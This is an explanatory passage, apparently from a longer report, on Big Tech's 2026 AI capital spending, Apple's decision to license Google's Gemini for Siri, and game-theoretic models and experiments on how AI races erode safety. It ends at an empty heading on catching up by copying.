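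In October 2026, Andy Jassy relied less on the distant future to justify Amazon's spending. He told investors that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were using the capacity almost as fast. He conceded that it would be "more convenient" to spread the spending over 25 years, but said the opportunity would not last that long.

### One in six

Pichai's and Zuckerberg's argument can be written as a calculation. Suppose that building wastes $200 billion if AI matters less than expected, and that holding back costs $1 trillion if AI proves decisive. Zuckerberg gave the $200 billion figure, but the $1 trillion is invented for this example because neither man said what falling behind would cost.

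Let p be the chance that AI proves decisive. A company that builds expects to lose 200 × (1 − p), and one that holds back expects to lose 1,000 × p. Building has the lower expected loss when p is above 200 ÷ 1,200, or one in six. Even a manager who thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that AI will disappoint should build, because p is then 20 per cent.

This assumes that building guarantees a company will keep up. If its rivals build too, it may spend the 200 and fall behind anyway, losing 1,200. The table shows how this risk, and errors in the other numbers, would change the result.

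| Assumption | Building pays if the chance that AI proves decisive is above |
|---|---|
| Waste of 200, loss of 1,000, and building always works | 17% |
| A company that builds still falls behind half the time | 33% |
| A company that builds still falls behind three times in four | 67% |
| Waste of 400, because rivals have spare capacity too | 29% |
| Loss of 500 instead of 1,000 | 29% |
| Loss of 200 instead of 1,000 | 50% |

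The 67 per cent figure would apply if four equally good companies built and only one could succeed. That assumption is too pessimistic for cloud computing, where three large firms are all growing, but it may be more accurate for consumer assistants if most people want only one.

The row with a waste of 400 is relevant to Pichai's point about spare machines. If Google alone overbuilt, it could use the extra capacity or rent it out, but if all four companies did, they would be trying to rent out idle machines at the same time and the rental price would fall.

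Rivals also make holding back so expensive. Much of the 1,000 is business that one of the four would take from another, and if none of them built, none would fall behind. AI may well create new business too, so the loss is not purely a transfer. But if each company follows the one-in-six rule, all four may build when they would all be better off building less.

The loss estimate is very hard to check. A manager who sees a 10 per cent chance of losing 10,000, and otherwise no loss, gets the same expected loss of 1,000. If the right probability is 2 per cent, the expected loss is 200, and building pays only if AI is more likely than not to prove decisive. Nobody can tell whether something that has never happened has a 10 per cent or a 2 per cent chance of happening, so a company that wants to build can almost always find an estimate that justifies it.

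In practice the companies are choosing how much to build, and the argument sets no limit. Suppose a company has already spent 200, and spending another 200 would cut its chance of falling behind from 30 per cent to 25. The extra money saves an expected 50 if AI proves decisive and wastes 200 if it does not, so it is worth spending only if p, the chance that AI proves decisive, is above 80 per cent. Pichai made his case when Alphabet was spending $13 billion a quarter. The same argument could be used to defend the $51.4 billion it spent in the third quarter of 2026, or twice that amount.

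The executives' case for building is stronger if superintelligence might arrive late rather than never, because building too early wastes much less money than building for something that never arrives. About 65 per cent of Alphabet's investment in computing infrastructure goes on servers and networking equipment, which it generally expects to use for six years. The rest goes on data centres, which last longer. If superintelligence came in five years instead of three and the machines stood idle for those two extra years, the servers would lose a third of their value. On spending of $200 billion, the waste would be about $50 billion, including some wear on the buildings. If not building would lose the company $1,000 billion, building would pay even if the probability of superintelligence arriving in three years were only about 5 per cent. The servers could lose value faster, though, if much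 better chips came out in the meantime.

### Cloud and advertising results

Cloud growth is the clearest evidence in support of the spending. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS grew 39 per cent, Microsoft's Azure 48 per cent and Google Cloud 103 per cent, all faster than in the previous quarter. Google Cloud had grown 82 per cent in the second quarter, according to Pichai (2026) in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. A glut of data centres would normally slow growth or lower prices.

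Profits rose too. Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026) gives AWS's operating income as $17.77 billion, up from $11.43 billion a year earlier. The increases at AWS and Google Cloud together come to $13.9 billion a quarter, or about $55 billion a year. That is about 25% of the roughly $220 billion Amazon and Alphabet spent on capital in 2025. This is a good return if it lasts, especially since some of that spending went on warehouses and Search rather than cloud computing.

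It may not last, because the companies have not yet deducted most of the cost of their new machines from profit. Accounting rules spread the price of a server over the years a company expects to use it. Alphabet's depreciation was $8.4 billion in the third quarter, about a sixth of what it spent. If its data centres last 20 years on average, each quarter of spending at the current rate adds roughly $1.6 billion to its quarterly costs. A year of that spending would add about $6.5 billion, more than half of Google Cloud's present operating income. Revenue has to keep growing quickly for profits to stay where they are.

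The evidence from advertising is more mixed. Meta's advertising revenue rose 26 per cent, with 10 per cent more ads shown and prices 14 per cent higher, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Posts 26% Ad Growth* (2026). Better AI for choosing which posts and ads to show people probably contributed, but these systems do a narrow job and do not need superintelligence. Higher capital spending also does not reliably bring faster advertising growth. Amazon's advertising revenue grew 11 per cent, and Microsoft's search and advertising revenue grew 12 per cent.

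Google's search revenue growth slowed to 12 per cent, from 19 per cent in the first quarter and 17 per cent in the second. Business Standard attributes the slowdown to Google's own AI summaries, which it says take traffic away from traditional search. If that is right, Google is funding some of the damage to its own search business, as one would expect from Arrow's replacement effect. The executives can still argue that Google would have lost more to ChatGPT if it had held back on AI.

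### The October sell-off

Alphabet published its results on 28 October 2026. The next day its shares fell 13 per cent, and it lost about $500 billion in market value, more than twice its planned capital spending for the year. Amazon reported its results that evening, and its shares fell 7 per cent in after-hours trading. On 30 October the companies in the Nasdaq 100, an index dominated by technology firms, lost more than $1 trillion in combined market value.

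*Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) attributes the fall partly to AI spending and the loss of free cash flow. A weak forecast from the chipmaker Intel also contributed. Alphabet had grown more slowly than analysts expected, and Amazon had given a cautious forecast for the holiday season. The $1 trillion is therefore a poor measure of investors' worry about data centres.

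Investors seemed willing to accept very high capital spending from a company whose main business was speeding up. Meta's shares rose more than 5 per cent after its results on 21 October, even though its free cash flow had turned negative and its capital spending was up 80 per cent. Microsoft's rose more than 2 per cent after it reported faster cloud growth and $45.2 billion of capital spending, less than the roughly $50.7 billion analysts had forecast. Investors were much harsher on Alphabet, whose cloud business had doubled while its search business slowed.

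A fall in share prices makes building more expensive. After a 13 per cent fall, Alphabet has to issue about 15 per cent more shares to raise the same $85 billion. But the fall does not refute the argument for building, because investors are guessing about p and the cost of falling behind, just as managers are. Investors had not given up on AI, since they valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion only weeks later.

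### Is the money for AGI?

Sceptics think AGI is mostly a label. In *Super Ultra Megaintelligence™*, the technology writer Siegler called the debate over the names AGI and superintelligence "mostly marketing", though he saw some strategy behind it because the word AGI had consequences in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. The AI Now Institute argued in 2025 that the promise of AGI helps companies raise money and put off questions about the harm they do now, since almost any expense or harm looks small beside a machine that could cure diseases or end scarcity. That year even Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called companies' announcements that they had reached AGI "nonsensical benchmark hacking".

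Fitzgerald counted how often executives said "superintelligence" on their October 2026 earnings calls and found no mentions at Amazon or Alphabet, the two companies with the largest budgets. He did not count "AGI", so they may have used the older term, but they defended their budgets by talking about customers, contracts and chips. Alphabet also sold $12.4 billion of shares that quarter. Weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu called AGI DeepMind's guiding ambition. If the label's main purpose were to raise money, the companies should use it most when they talk to investors, so this pattern suggests that the goal is more useful for attracting researchers than shareholders.

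In its results, Meta (2026) quoted Zuckerberg on progress towards "personal superintelligence for everyone" before giving any financial figures. Meta is therefore presenting this goal to investors as well, perhaps because it has no large cloud business to show them.

The claim about regulation is harder to test. Talk of enormous future benefits can make the downsides of regulation look large, and talk of approaching superintelligence can make present problems such as privacy seem minor. But a company that says it may soon build AI more capable than people also gives governments a strong reason to regulate it.

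The best reply to the sceptics is that cloud customers and AGI researchers use the same machines. A company can train a new model on a group of chips one month and rent them to a bank the next. Training a frontier model does require a very large number of closely connected chips, while a cloud company can answer customers' requests from many smaller sites. But most of the chips, power and buildings serve either purpose, so a company does not have to decide in advance how much of its budget is for AGI.

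Amazon's spending makes sense without AGI, as long as customers keep buying the capacity. Meta's is harder to explain without AGI. In the third quarter, capital spending was 54 per cent of revenue at Meta, 49 per cent at Microsoft, 40 per cent at Alphabet and 38 per cent at Amazon. Meta and Microsoft have also been the most explicit about pursuing superintelligence, but four companies are too few to establish a pattern, and Amazon's percentage is low partly because most of its revenue comes from selling goods. Meta does have an ordinary use for many of its chips, since its Muse agent needs a lot of computing. Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as efficient within a year, but says Muse will be profitable only when revenue has grown too.

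Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer and cloud company, has a more ambitious stated goal than Amazon and a much smaller budget. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was certain to arrive and that the final aim was artificial superintelligence. Alibaba had promised in February 2025 to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and Wu said it would add to that. Alphabet spent almost as much in the third quarter of 2026 alone. US export controls restrict which Nvidia chips Alibaba can buy, so its budget partly reflects which chips are available. Like Amazon, it can rent its machines to cloud customers if superintelligence takes longer than Wu expects.

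## Apple: what happened to a company that held back

Apple is the closest thing to a comparison case for the companies in this race. It is similar in size to Alphabet and Microsoft but has set no public goal of building AGI. Its capital expenditure was about $9 billion in the financial year to September 2026, less than it had been three years earlier. Alphabet spent that much every 16 days in the third quarter of 2026.

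Apple held back only partly by choice. It tried to build the models for a much better version of Siri, its voice assistant, but didn't finish them on time and then licensed Google's.

### Small models and a late Siri

In June 2024 Apple announced Apple Intelligence, a set of AI features for its phones, tablets and computers. The language model on the phone had about 3 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns), few enough to fit in the phone's memory. Harder requests went to a larger model on Apple's servers, in a system called Private Cloud Compute, and users could choose to send some questions to ChatGPT.

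Running a model on the phone protects privacy and saves Apple money, because the customer pays for the chip and the electricity. But a model small enough to run on a phone contains much less knowledge than a frontier model and is worse at reasoning. The State of AI Report's *Why We Were Wrong About Apple* revisits a 2024 forecast that Apple's research would drive personal AI on devices. Personal AI did come to devices, but rival assistants and small models that anyone can download drove the trend instead.

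Apple had also promised that Siri would soon understand what was on the screen, search a user's messages and emails, and carry out tasks across several apps. It advertised these abilities with the iPhone 16 that autumn but postponed them in March 2025. Bloomberg reported that a manager had told staff the new features failed up to a third of the time. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, later said that his engineers could not make the first design reliable enough and had started again with a second one. Some iPhone buyers sued over the missing features.

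Apple therefore felt the pressure of the race too. Google responded to ChatGPT by releasing Bard too early, while Apple advertised a product it had not finished and then delayed its release.

### Departures

Bloomberg also reported in March 2025 that Tim Cook, then chief executive, had lost confidence in John Giannandrea, the head of AI, and had put Mike Rockwell in charge of Siri. In July Ruoming Pang, who led the team building Apple's models, left for Meta, which had reportedly offered him more than $200 million. By August, according to the Financial Times, about a dozen of Apple's AI staff had gone to rivals that year. Pang's team reportedly had only 50 to 60 people, so even a few departures mattered.

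Shortly before Pang left, Bloomberg reported that Apple was considering OpenAI's or Anthropic's models for Siri and that this had hurt morale on his team. Renting models can make it harder for a company to keep the researchers who build its own, because they have less reason to stay if it may use somebody else's. Apple's lack of an AGI goal may also have made it less attractive to researchers, although DeepMind has that goal and still lost many of them.

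In December 2025 Apple announced that Giannandrea would retire and that Amar Subramanya would become vice president of AI. Subramanya came from Microsoft and had previously led engineering for Google's Gemini assistant. Cook announced his own retirement in April 2026, and John Ternus, the head of hardware engineering, replaced him on 1 September, according to Fortune (2026). Cook left after a run of record sales, so his departure is poor evidence of a crisis over AI.

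### The agreement with Google

On 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement. Apple would build its next generation of models on Gemini and Google's cloud technology, and Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple's devices and Private Cloud Compute. The joint statement (Google, 2026) describes Google's technology as "the most capable foundation" for Apple's models. BetaNews' *Apple turns to Google Gemini to power the future of Apple Intelligence* adds that Google is not allowed to train its own models on Apple users' data.

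The companies did not disclose the price. Bloomberg had reported in 2025 that Apple would pay about $1 billion a year for a custom model with 1.2 trillion parameters, about 400 times as many as the model on the phone. MacDailyNews (2026) reports that some analysts later suggested the whole deal could be worth several billion dollars. TechBriefly (2026) cites an unnamed source who said the agreement was not exclusive, and reports that Apple had tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic first.

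If the $1 billion figure is right, Apple pays Google about 40 cents a year for each of its 2.5 billion active devices. It also has to pay for the computers that run the model. But Google pays Apple much more. Evidence in the US government's case against Google showed that it paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine on Apple's devices. Apple already depended on Google for AI before this agreement, since it had trained its 2024 models on Google's TPU chips.

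Apple presented the result, called Siri AI, in June 2026. *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC* (Stan, 2026) reports that it used a custom Gemini model and Nvidia chips, and was part of a family of five new models with three levels of privacy protection. Users do not interact with Google's Gemini assistant or see its brand. Analysts quoted by Tom's Guide described Gemini as a base layer on which Apple builds its own systems.

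In July Cook told investors that Apple used both its own data centres and other companies' clouds. Snell's transcript, *One last time, this is Tim* (2026), also records that Apple would not at first offer Siri AI in China, or on iPhones and iPads in the European Union. Apple still had problems with regulators after buying a model.

### Results since 2023

The table compares Apple with three companies that built much more. Apple's capital spending figures cover financial years ending in September, and the other companies' 2026 figures are their own forecasts.

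| | Capital spending in 2026 as a multiple of 2023 | Free cash flow, quarter to September 2023 ($ billion) | Free cash flow, quarter to September 2026 ($ billion) | Share price at end of 2025 as a multiple of end of 2022 | Share price at end of 2025 as a multiple of end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 0.8 | 19.4 | 25.8 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Alphabet | about 6 | 22.6 | −9.1 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| Microsoft | about 4 | 20.7 | 18.6 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
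| Meta | about 5 | 13.6 | −2.1 | 5.5 | 1.9 |

Apple's free cash flow for the financial year was $136.1 billion, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple’s capital-light AI strategy propels free cash flow to $136.1 billion* (2026). Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together had about $105 billion in the same twelve months. Apple returned roughly $102 billion to shareholders through dividends and buybacks, while Alphabet was selling new shares to pay for data centres.

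Apple's customers kept buying iPhones even though its AI was weak. iPhone sales rose from about $201 billion in the 2023 financial year to $254.1 billion in 2026, with growth of 21 per cent in the last year alone (Evans, 2026, *Apple Q4 financials*). Nearly all of that growth came before Siri AI was available to the public. None of the other three companies depends on devices nearly as much. Meta's headset and smart-glasses division, for example, earned only about $2 billion in revenue in 2025.

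Investors' judgement was less clear. From the end of 2022, Apple's share price grew about as fast as Microsoft's and more slowly than Alphabet's or Meta's. Starting then flatters Meta, whose shares had lost almost two thirds of their value that year, but Meta's shares also grew faster than Apple's from the end of 2023. The mood among investors changed in the autumn of 2026, when Alphabet's shares fell 13 per cent in a day, though Alphabet was still worth roughly three times as much as at the end of 2022. Wheatley (2026) reported in *Apple's stock drops as new CEO John Ternus delivers his first earnings* that Apple's shares also fell after its results on 2 November.

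Apple's capital spending also understates what it spends on AI, because renting servers counts as an ordinary expense, while buying them counts as capital spending. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Apple, Adding It Up*, found Apple's AI costs among its rent and licence commitments, which run to 2030. Apple's research and development spending also rose 32 per cent in the 2026 financial year, to $45.8 billion. But the $136.1 billion of free cash flow is what remained after Apple's payments so far for rent, licences and research.

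### Keeping the cash

On a favourable reading, Apple has shown that a company can rent frontier models instead of spending heavily to build its own. Dubach argues in *Apple's AI Bet* that Apple was betting that language models would become a commodity and that most of the profit would go to whoever controls distribution and the relationship with customers. Given the order of events, this looks partly like a strategy Apple found after its own models had disappointed, though it may still be a good one.

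AI also threatens Apple less than it threatens Google. Google may lose a search when someone asks ChatGPT a question, but that person is often using an iPhone. OpenAI's and Meta's apps make the phone more useful, and Apple can take a commission on some of their subscriptions. In terms of the bidding examples, Apple could expect to lose relatively little if a rival succeeded, so it had less reason to spend.

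Renting also changes the calculation that Pichai and Zuckerberg used to defend building. In that example, building wastes $200 billion if AI disappoints, and holding back loses $1 trillion if AI proves decisive. If a company can instead rent for $10 billion, and doing so reduces the $1 trillion loss to $100 billion, renting is the better choice unless the chance of AI proving decisive is above 63 per cent. If renting only cuts the loss to $500 billion, the threshold falls to 27 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they show that the disagreement about Apple is over how much of the value a company can keep when it does not own the model.

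### Paying later

Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026), in *Apple is handing AI power to its rival Google*, warns that Apple risks relying too heavily on a competitor and giving it leverage. Joux (2026), in *Apple s’associe à Alphabet pour intégrer Gemini aux iPhone*, calls the bet risky because Gemini is now on both iPhones and Android phones. Google can offer its best features on Android first, and if Siri AI improves, Google will know when the contract comes up for renewal that much of the improvement came from its own models.

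Apple is also late with agents. Its annual report for the 2026 financial year warned that agents might exceed their permissions and that Apple had limited ability to supervise those made by other companies. Two months after Meta launched Muse, Apple had no true agent of its own. This caution may be wise, given the security problems that followed. But if people come to do most things through an agent, they may care less about which phone it runs on. When an analyst asked in July about possible devices from OpenAI and SpaceX, Ternus said only that Apple had great opportunities and was focused on its own plans.

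Holding back has not protected Apple from the cost of its rivals' spending. AI data centres have pushed up the price of memory, which Apple needs for every device it sells, and Cook called the increase a "hundred-year flood". Apple raised its prices but still expects its gross margin to fall to between 45 and 46 per cent in the December quarter, from 46.9 per cent in the previous quarter, excluding tariff refunds. On expected revenue of about $155 billion, the drop would cost Apple roughly $2 billion in three months, twice the reported annual price of Gemini. Six Colors' *He admit it!* (2026) attributes the whole drop to memory prices, while Evans also lists the cost of introducing Siri AI.

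Siri AI will cost more to run as more people use it. Apple gives iCloud+ storage subscribers a larger daily allowance, so heavy users may pay some of the cost. Cook said in July that the balance between the costs and the extra subscriptions was still uncertain.

### What renting depends on

Apple's results cannot show which reading is right, partly because Siri AI was only weeks old when the financial year ended. Apple would probably have sold many iPhones in 2026 whatever it had done about AI. The harm that Olson and Joux fear would also come later, when Apple renews the contract or when people choose their next phone.

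Few other companies could copy Apple. It controls the devices, their operating system and the interface to the assistant, so it can put Google's model behind its own brand and replace it later without asking customers to change anything. Google also has a strong reason to stay on good terms with Apple, which sends it so many searches. Meta has no phone business of comparable size. If it rented a rival's model for Muse, the supplier could offer much the same agent directly to Meta's users.

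A supplier can also cut off access. In June 2025 Anthropic ended most of its direct supply of Claude to Windsurf, a programming-tool company, at short notice after reports that OpenAI was going to buy it. Anthropic's chief science officer said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Apple is unlikely to lose Gemini suddenly, because it is far larger than Windsurf and has a multi-year contract. It is more likely to face a higher price at renewal.

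How high that price could go depends on the number of good suppliers. Suppose a much worse Siri would reduce Apple's iPhone sales by 5 per cent, or $12.7 billion a year. At a gross margin of about 40 per cent, Apple would lose around $5 billion of profit, so a sole supplier could charge almost that much. Two suppliers with equally good models would undercut each other until the price was close to the cost of providing the service. Apple had a choice of suppliers in 2025. Bloomberg reported that Anthropic had asked for several billion dollars a year, rising sharply over time, but Apple could turn to Google instead.

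CRN Asia's *Why did Apple ditch OpenAI for Google* describes losing the default place on Apple's devices as a serious setback for OpenAI, which remains available as an option. OpenAI and Anthropic can compete for Apple's next contract only if they keep up with Google, which requires the spending that Apple has avoided. If all of these companies had held back in 2023 as Apple did, Apple would have had no Gemini to rent.

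## What models and experiments show about racing and safety

Companies racing to build AGI have often changed their plans after a rival acted, but usually for several reasons at once, so the effect of rivalry is hard to isolate. For example, nobody can know how long Google would have kept testing Bard if ChatGPT had not come out in late 2022. Researchers have therefore studied AI races using mathematical models, in which they can change one factor at a time, and experiments in which paid participants play a simplified race.

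### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, so precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the winner chose 0.7, there is a 30 per cent chance of disaster, however careful the other teams were.

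A large µ means skill matters more than cutting corners. Another number, e for enmity, describes how much a team minds losing. The team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so it does not care who wins if e is 0 and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose two teams have µ and e both equal to 1, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. Both have set their safety at 0.8, and one considers lowering it by 0.01. This would raise its chance of winning by about 0.01, and winning is worth 0.8 to it, so it would gain about 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI would now be 0.01 more likely to fail, a loss of 0.005. The team therefore does better by lowering its safety, and the other team has the same incentive. Both keep lowering it until they reach 0.5, where the gain and the loss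 are equal and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team then has a 25 per cent chance of building a working AI first, compared with 50 per cent if both had chosen full safety.

For n teams, the result depends on what they know about capabilities. In the table, x is a team's own capability and Δ is the leader's advantage over the second-place team.

| What each team knows | Safety level (at most 1) | Chance of disaster |
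|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), or 0 if µ ≥ en |
| Only its own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − µn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)] if µ < en − e + 1; otherwise (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| Everyone's | Δ/e for the leader | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] if µ < e; otherwise add (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

These formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| | Nobody's capability known | Only its own | Everyone's |
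|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, µ = 1, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Less enmity between teams always makes the race safer. More teams usually make it more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With the importance of skill (µ) at 5 and enmity (e) at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 3 per cent with two teams but 1.3 per cent with five. The risk falls because only weak teams cut corners in that situation, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

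A more surprising result is that the race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. When every team's capability is public, the leader can be only as careful as its lead allows, so two evenly matched teams take almost no precautions.

AI companies are much closer to the model's public case, in which teams know each other's capabilities, than they were in 2013, since independent firms score new models soon after release and researchers move between labs. The harmful information in the model is about capability, so this is not an argument against publishing safety tests. Armstrong and colleagues suggested merging teams and building trust between them. Investment in a rival can also reduce enmity a little. If a team gained a seventh of the value of its rival's success, roughly Google's stake in Anthropic, its enmity (e) would be about 0.86. If both teams had that level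 of enmity, the chance of disaster in the worked example would fall from 50 to 42 per cent.

### When regulation helps and when it harms

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) stud ​ies when a regulator could improve on what competitors choose for themselves. The race it models has many rounds, with some income in each and a large prize at the end. A developer that skips safety saves money and moves s times as fast. If it always skips safety, it has a probability p of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned. If others find out that it skipped safety, it earns nothing that round. The researchers used evolutionary game theory, which assumes that developers copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating the best strategy.

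When a very large prize is close, two careful developers can each expect half of it. Two careless developers reach it s times as fast but lose it with probability p, so both are better off being careful if s(1 − p) is less than 1, which means p is above 1 − 1/s. But a careless developer racing a careful one can take the whole prize, so carelessness spreads unless p is above 1 − 1/(3s). If skipping safety makes a developer 50 per cent faster, these two thresholds for p are 33 and 78 per cent.

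When the risk is between 33 and 78 per cent, developers skip safety even though they would all be better off if none did, so regulation helps. Above 78 per cent, they are careful without being forced. Below 33 per cent, they earn more by skipping safety, and requiring it would make them worse off. As the number of competitors rises above two, regulation helps across a wider range of risks, until no risk is high enough to make developers careful on their own.

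If the prize is very distant, developers can play safe to protect their income in each round, even when the risk is low enough that moving faster would benefit them all. Han and colleagues recommend less monitoring in some of these cases.

Whether regulation does harm depends on whose welfare counts. The model adds up the developers' earnings, and even when it includes shared damage, only the competitors share it. A gamble with a 30 per cent chance of disaster may be worthwhile for a developer even if it is terrible for everyone else. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) argues that the risks of such races fall more on individual developers or users than on society. That may be true of a faulty product but not of the kind of disaster in Armstrong and colleagues' model. If outsiders bear most of the damage, regulation would be worthwhile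 at a much lower risk than 33 per cent.

Later work by Han's group looked for rules that do less harm when the risk is low. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) summarises results in which punishing every unsafe developer held back useful innovation. Punishing only developers that had voluntarily promised to be safe mostly avoided this and still reduced unsafe behaviour where it was harmful. AI companies' safety policies are a weak version of such promises, because several let a company lower its standards if a rival does.

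### An AI race played for money

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 340 completed the experiment. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test of the rules. The main analysis covers 338 people in 172 pairs, with an average age of 28.5. Each person received £2 and could earn up to £5 more.

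Each pair played two companies in a technology race. In every round, both players chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. They earned 1 point each if both chose Safe and 2 each if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. From the fifth round on, the race had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied got 50 each.

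A winner could lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this rose in proportion to the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, reaching 10, 60 or 90 per cent for a winner who had chosen it in every round. Players who tied for first place faced the same risk, but losers faced none.

| Maximum risk | Players | Unsafe choices from round 2 | Players from South Africa |
|---|---|---|---|
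| 10% | 97 | 64.0% | 69% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% | 23% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% | 43% |

The data supported neither of the two predictions the researchers had registered in advance. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent instead of 60, but there was almost no difference (Cohen's d was 0.03, meaning the gap between the averages was 3 per cent of the typical spread among players). The researchers also expected players' attitudes to risk to affect how often they chose Unsafe, but choices in a separate gambling task did not predict this.

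The researchers added the 10 per cent version after seeing how people had played the others. People chose Unsafe more often in it than in the 60 and 90 per cent versions, with effect sizes of 0.34 and 0.32. These effects are small to moderate and were only just statistically significant. Differences between the groups of players may partly explain them, because the researchers ran the versions at different times and the share of South African players varied greatly. The effects were no longer significant after the researchers controlled for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

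Players reacted more clearly to each other's moves. A player with a 50 per cent chance of choosing Unsafe after the rival played Safe would have a 57 to 70 per cent chance after the rival played Unsafe, depending on the analysis. The lowest figure comes from the type of analysis the researchers had registered in advance, and that effect narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). People who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later.

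The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had chosen Safe in the previous round, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048), and it was not significant when the analysis left out first-round choices (p = 0.11). When a player had just chosen Unsafe, being ahead slightly increased the estimated likelihood of choosing it again.

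The rules also gave players who fell behind a reason to take risks. A losing player could choose Unsafe without danger unless it brought them level or into the lead. A single Unsafe choice could also add many points. In a nine-round race against someone who always played Safe, a player who also always played Safe earned 59 points. One Unsafe choice raised the expected total to about 103 points when the maximum risk was 60 per cent, and to 99 when it was 90 per cent. This may help explain why raising the maximum risk made so little difference.

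Fernández Domingos and Han also built a computer model with four simple strategies. Always choosing Unsafe did best when the maximum risk was 10 per cent. At 60 per cent, the best strategy was to start with Unsafe and then copy the rival's last move, and at 90 per cent it was to start with Safe and then copy. The opening moves matter a lot when both players copy each other, because two players who start with Safe will keep choosing it.

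The experiment had no group that played without a rival, so it cannot show that competition made people less careful. It also left out harm to other people, and its participants, who played online for a few pounds, may not act like company executives with lawyers and boards. Fernández Domingos and Han acknowledge that the races were short and simplified, and that the findings about rivals' moves came from unplanned analyses.

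*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes the same game played by AI language models, including races with more than two companies. The models followed more extreme policies than people did, so they are a poor substitute for human participants.

### What AI risk specialists expect

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 specialists from 37 countries to rate 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The three rounds took place between September and November 2025.

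The specialists rated competitive dynamics, meaning a race that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems, at 3.49 out of 5 for severity. That score tied for the highest with those for dangerous AI capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. On average, they estimated a 16.6 per cent chance that competition would cause a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies continued as they were. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to something like democracy, so a purely financial disaster could count.

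With practical, cost-effective measures to reduce the risk, the average estimate fell to 7 per cent. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell proportionally less, from 21.5 to 12 per cent. The panel may think racing is easier to fix than some other dangers, but the survey did not specify the measures, so panel members may have imagined different ones.

These figures show how worried the specialists are, but they are not reliable forecasts. Participants rated only risks they said they knew about, some had volunteered for the study, and few had a record of accurate forecasting. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. The study is also not independent evidence for the models, because it cites Armstrong and colleagues and Han is one of its many co-authors.

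### Does safety always slow a company down?

Both models assume that safety work slows development, and some of it clearly takes time. An outside group cannot thoroughly test a new model in a day. But other safety work makes the product better or prevents later delays. Meta's agent Muse would have been much harder to sell without its security features, and dealing with incidents has taken up more of Meta's staff time. Han and colleagues accept that repeated unsafe behaviour might lengthen the race, a possibility their model leaves out.

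However, companies may skip safety even if it slows them only slightly. In Han and colleagues' model, if skipping safety makes a developer just 5 per cent faster, developers would skip it at any risk between about 5 and 68 per cent, even though they would all be better off being careful. They would do so because the faster developer gets the entire prize.

If the faster developer got 60 per cent of the prize and the slower one 40, the upper threshold would drop from 68 to roughly 20 per cent. The market's division of rewards can therefore matter more than the time safety takes.

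### Is there one winner?

So far, neither cloud computing nor frontier AI models have a single winner. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a research review, notes that most existing models of the AI race assume that the winner takes all. It argues that AI development could be more cooperative if, for example, labs tested each other's systems or shared exceptional profits widely.

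The market for personal agents may be more concentrated, because people have little reason to give several agents access to their email. The strongest case for a single winner is that a lead of a few months could keep growing if future models can greatly speed up the development of their successors. DeepMind already credits some of its progress to help from AI, but its rivals use AI in their research too.

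Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that being slightly ahead would let anyone dominate. They describe AI progress as a series of capability levels. Someone at level 30 might overpower rivals at level 15, but probably not rivals at level 29. They write mainly about countries, but a company that wants the whole market also needs a large and lasting lead.

Leads among the top companies may not last long. Google fell behind and then caught up within months in 2026. But Meta has not yet closed the gap, despite heavy hiring and spending.

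### Catching up by copying

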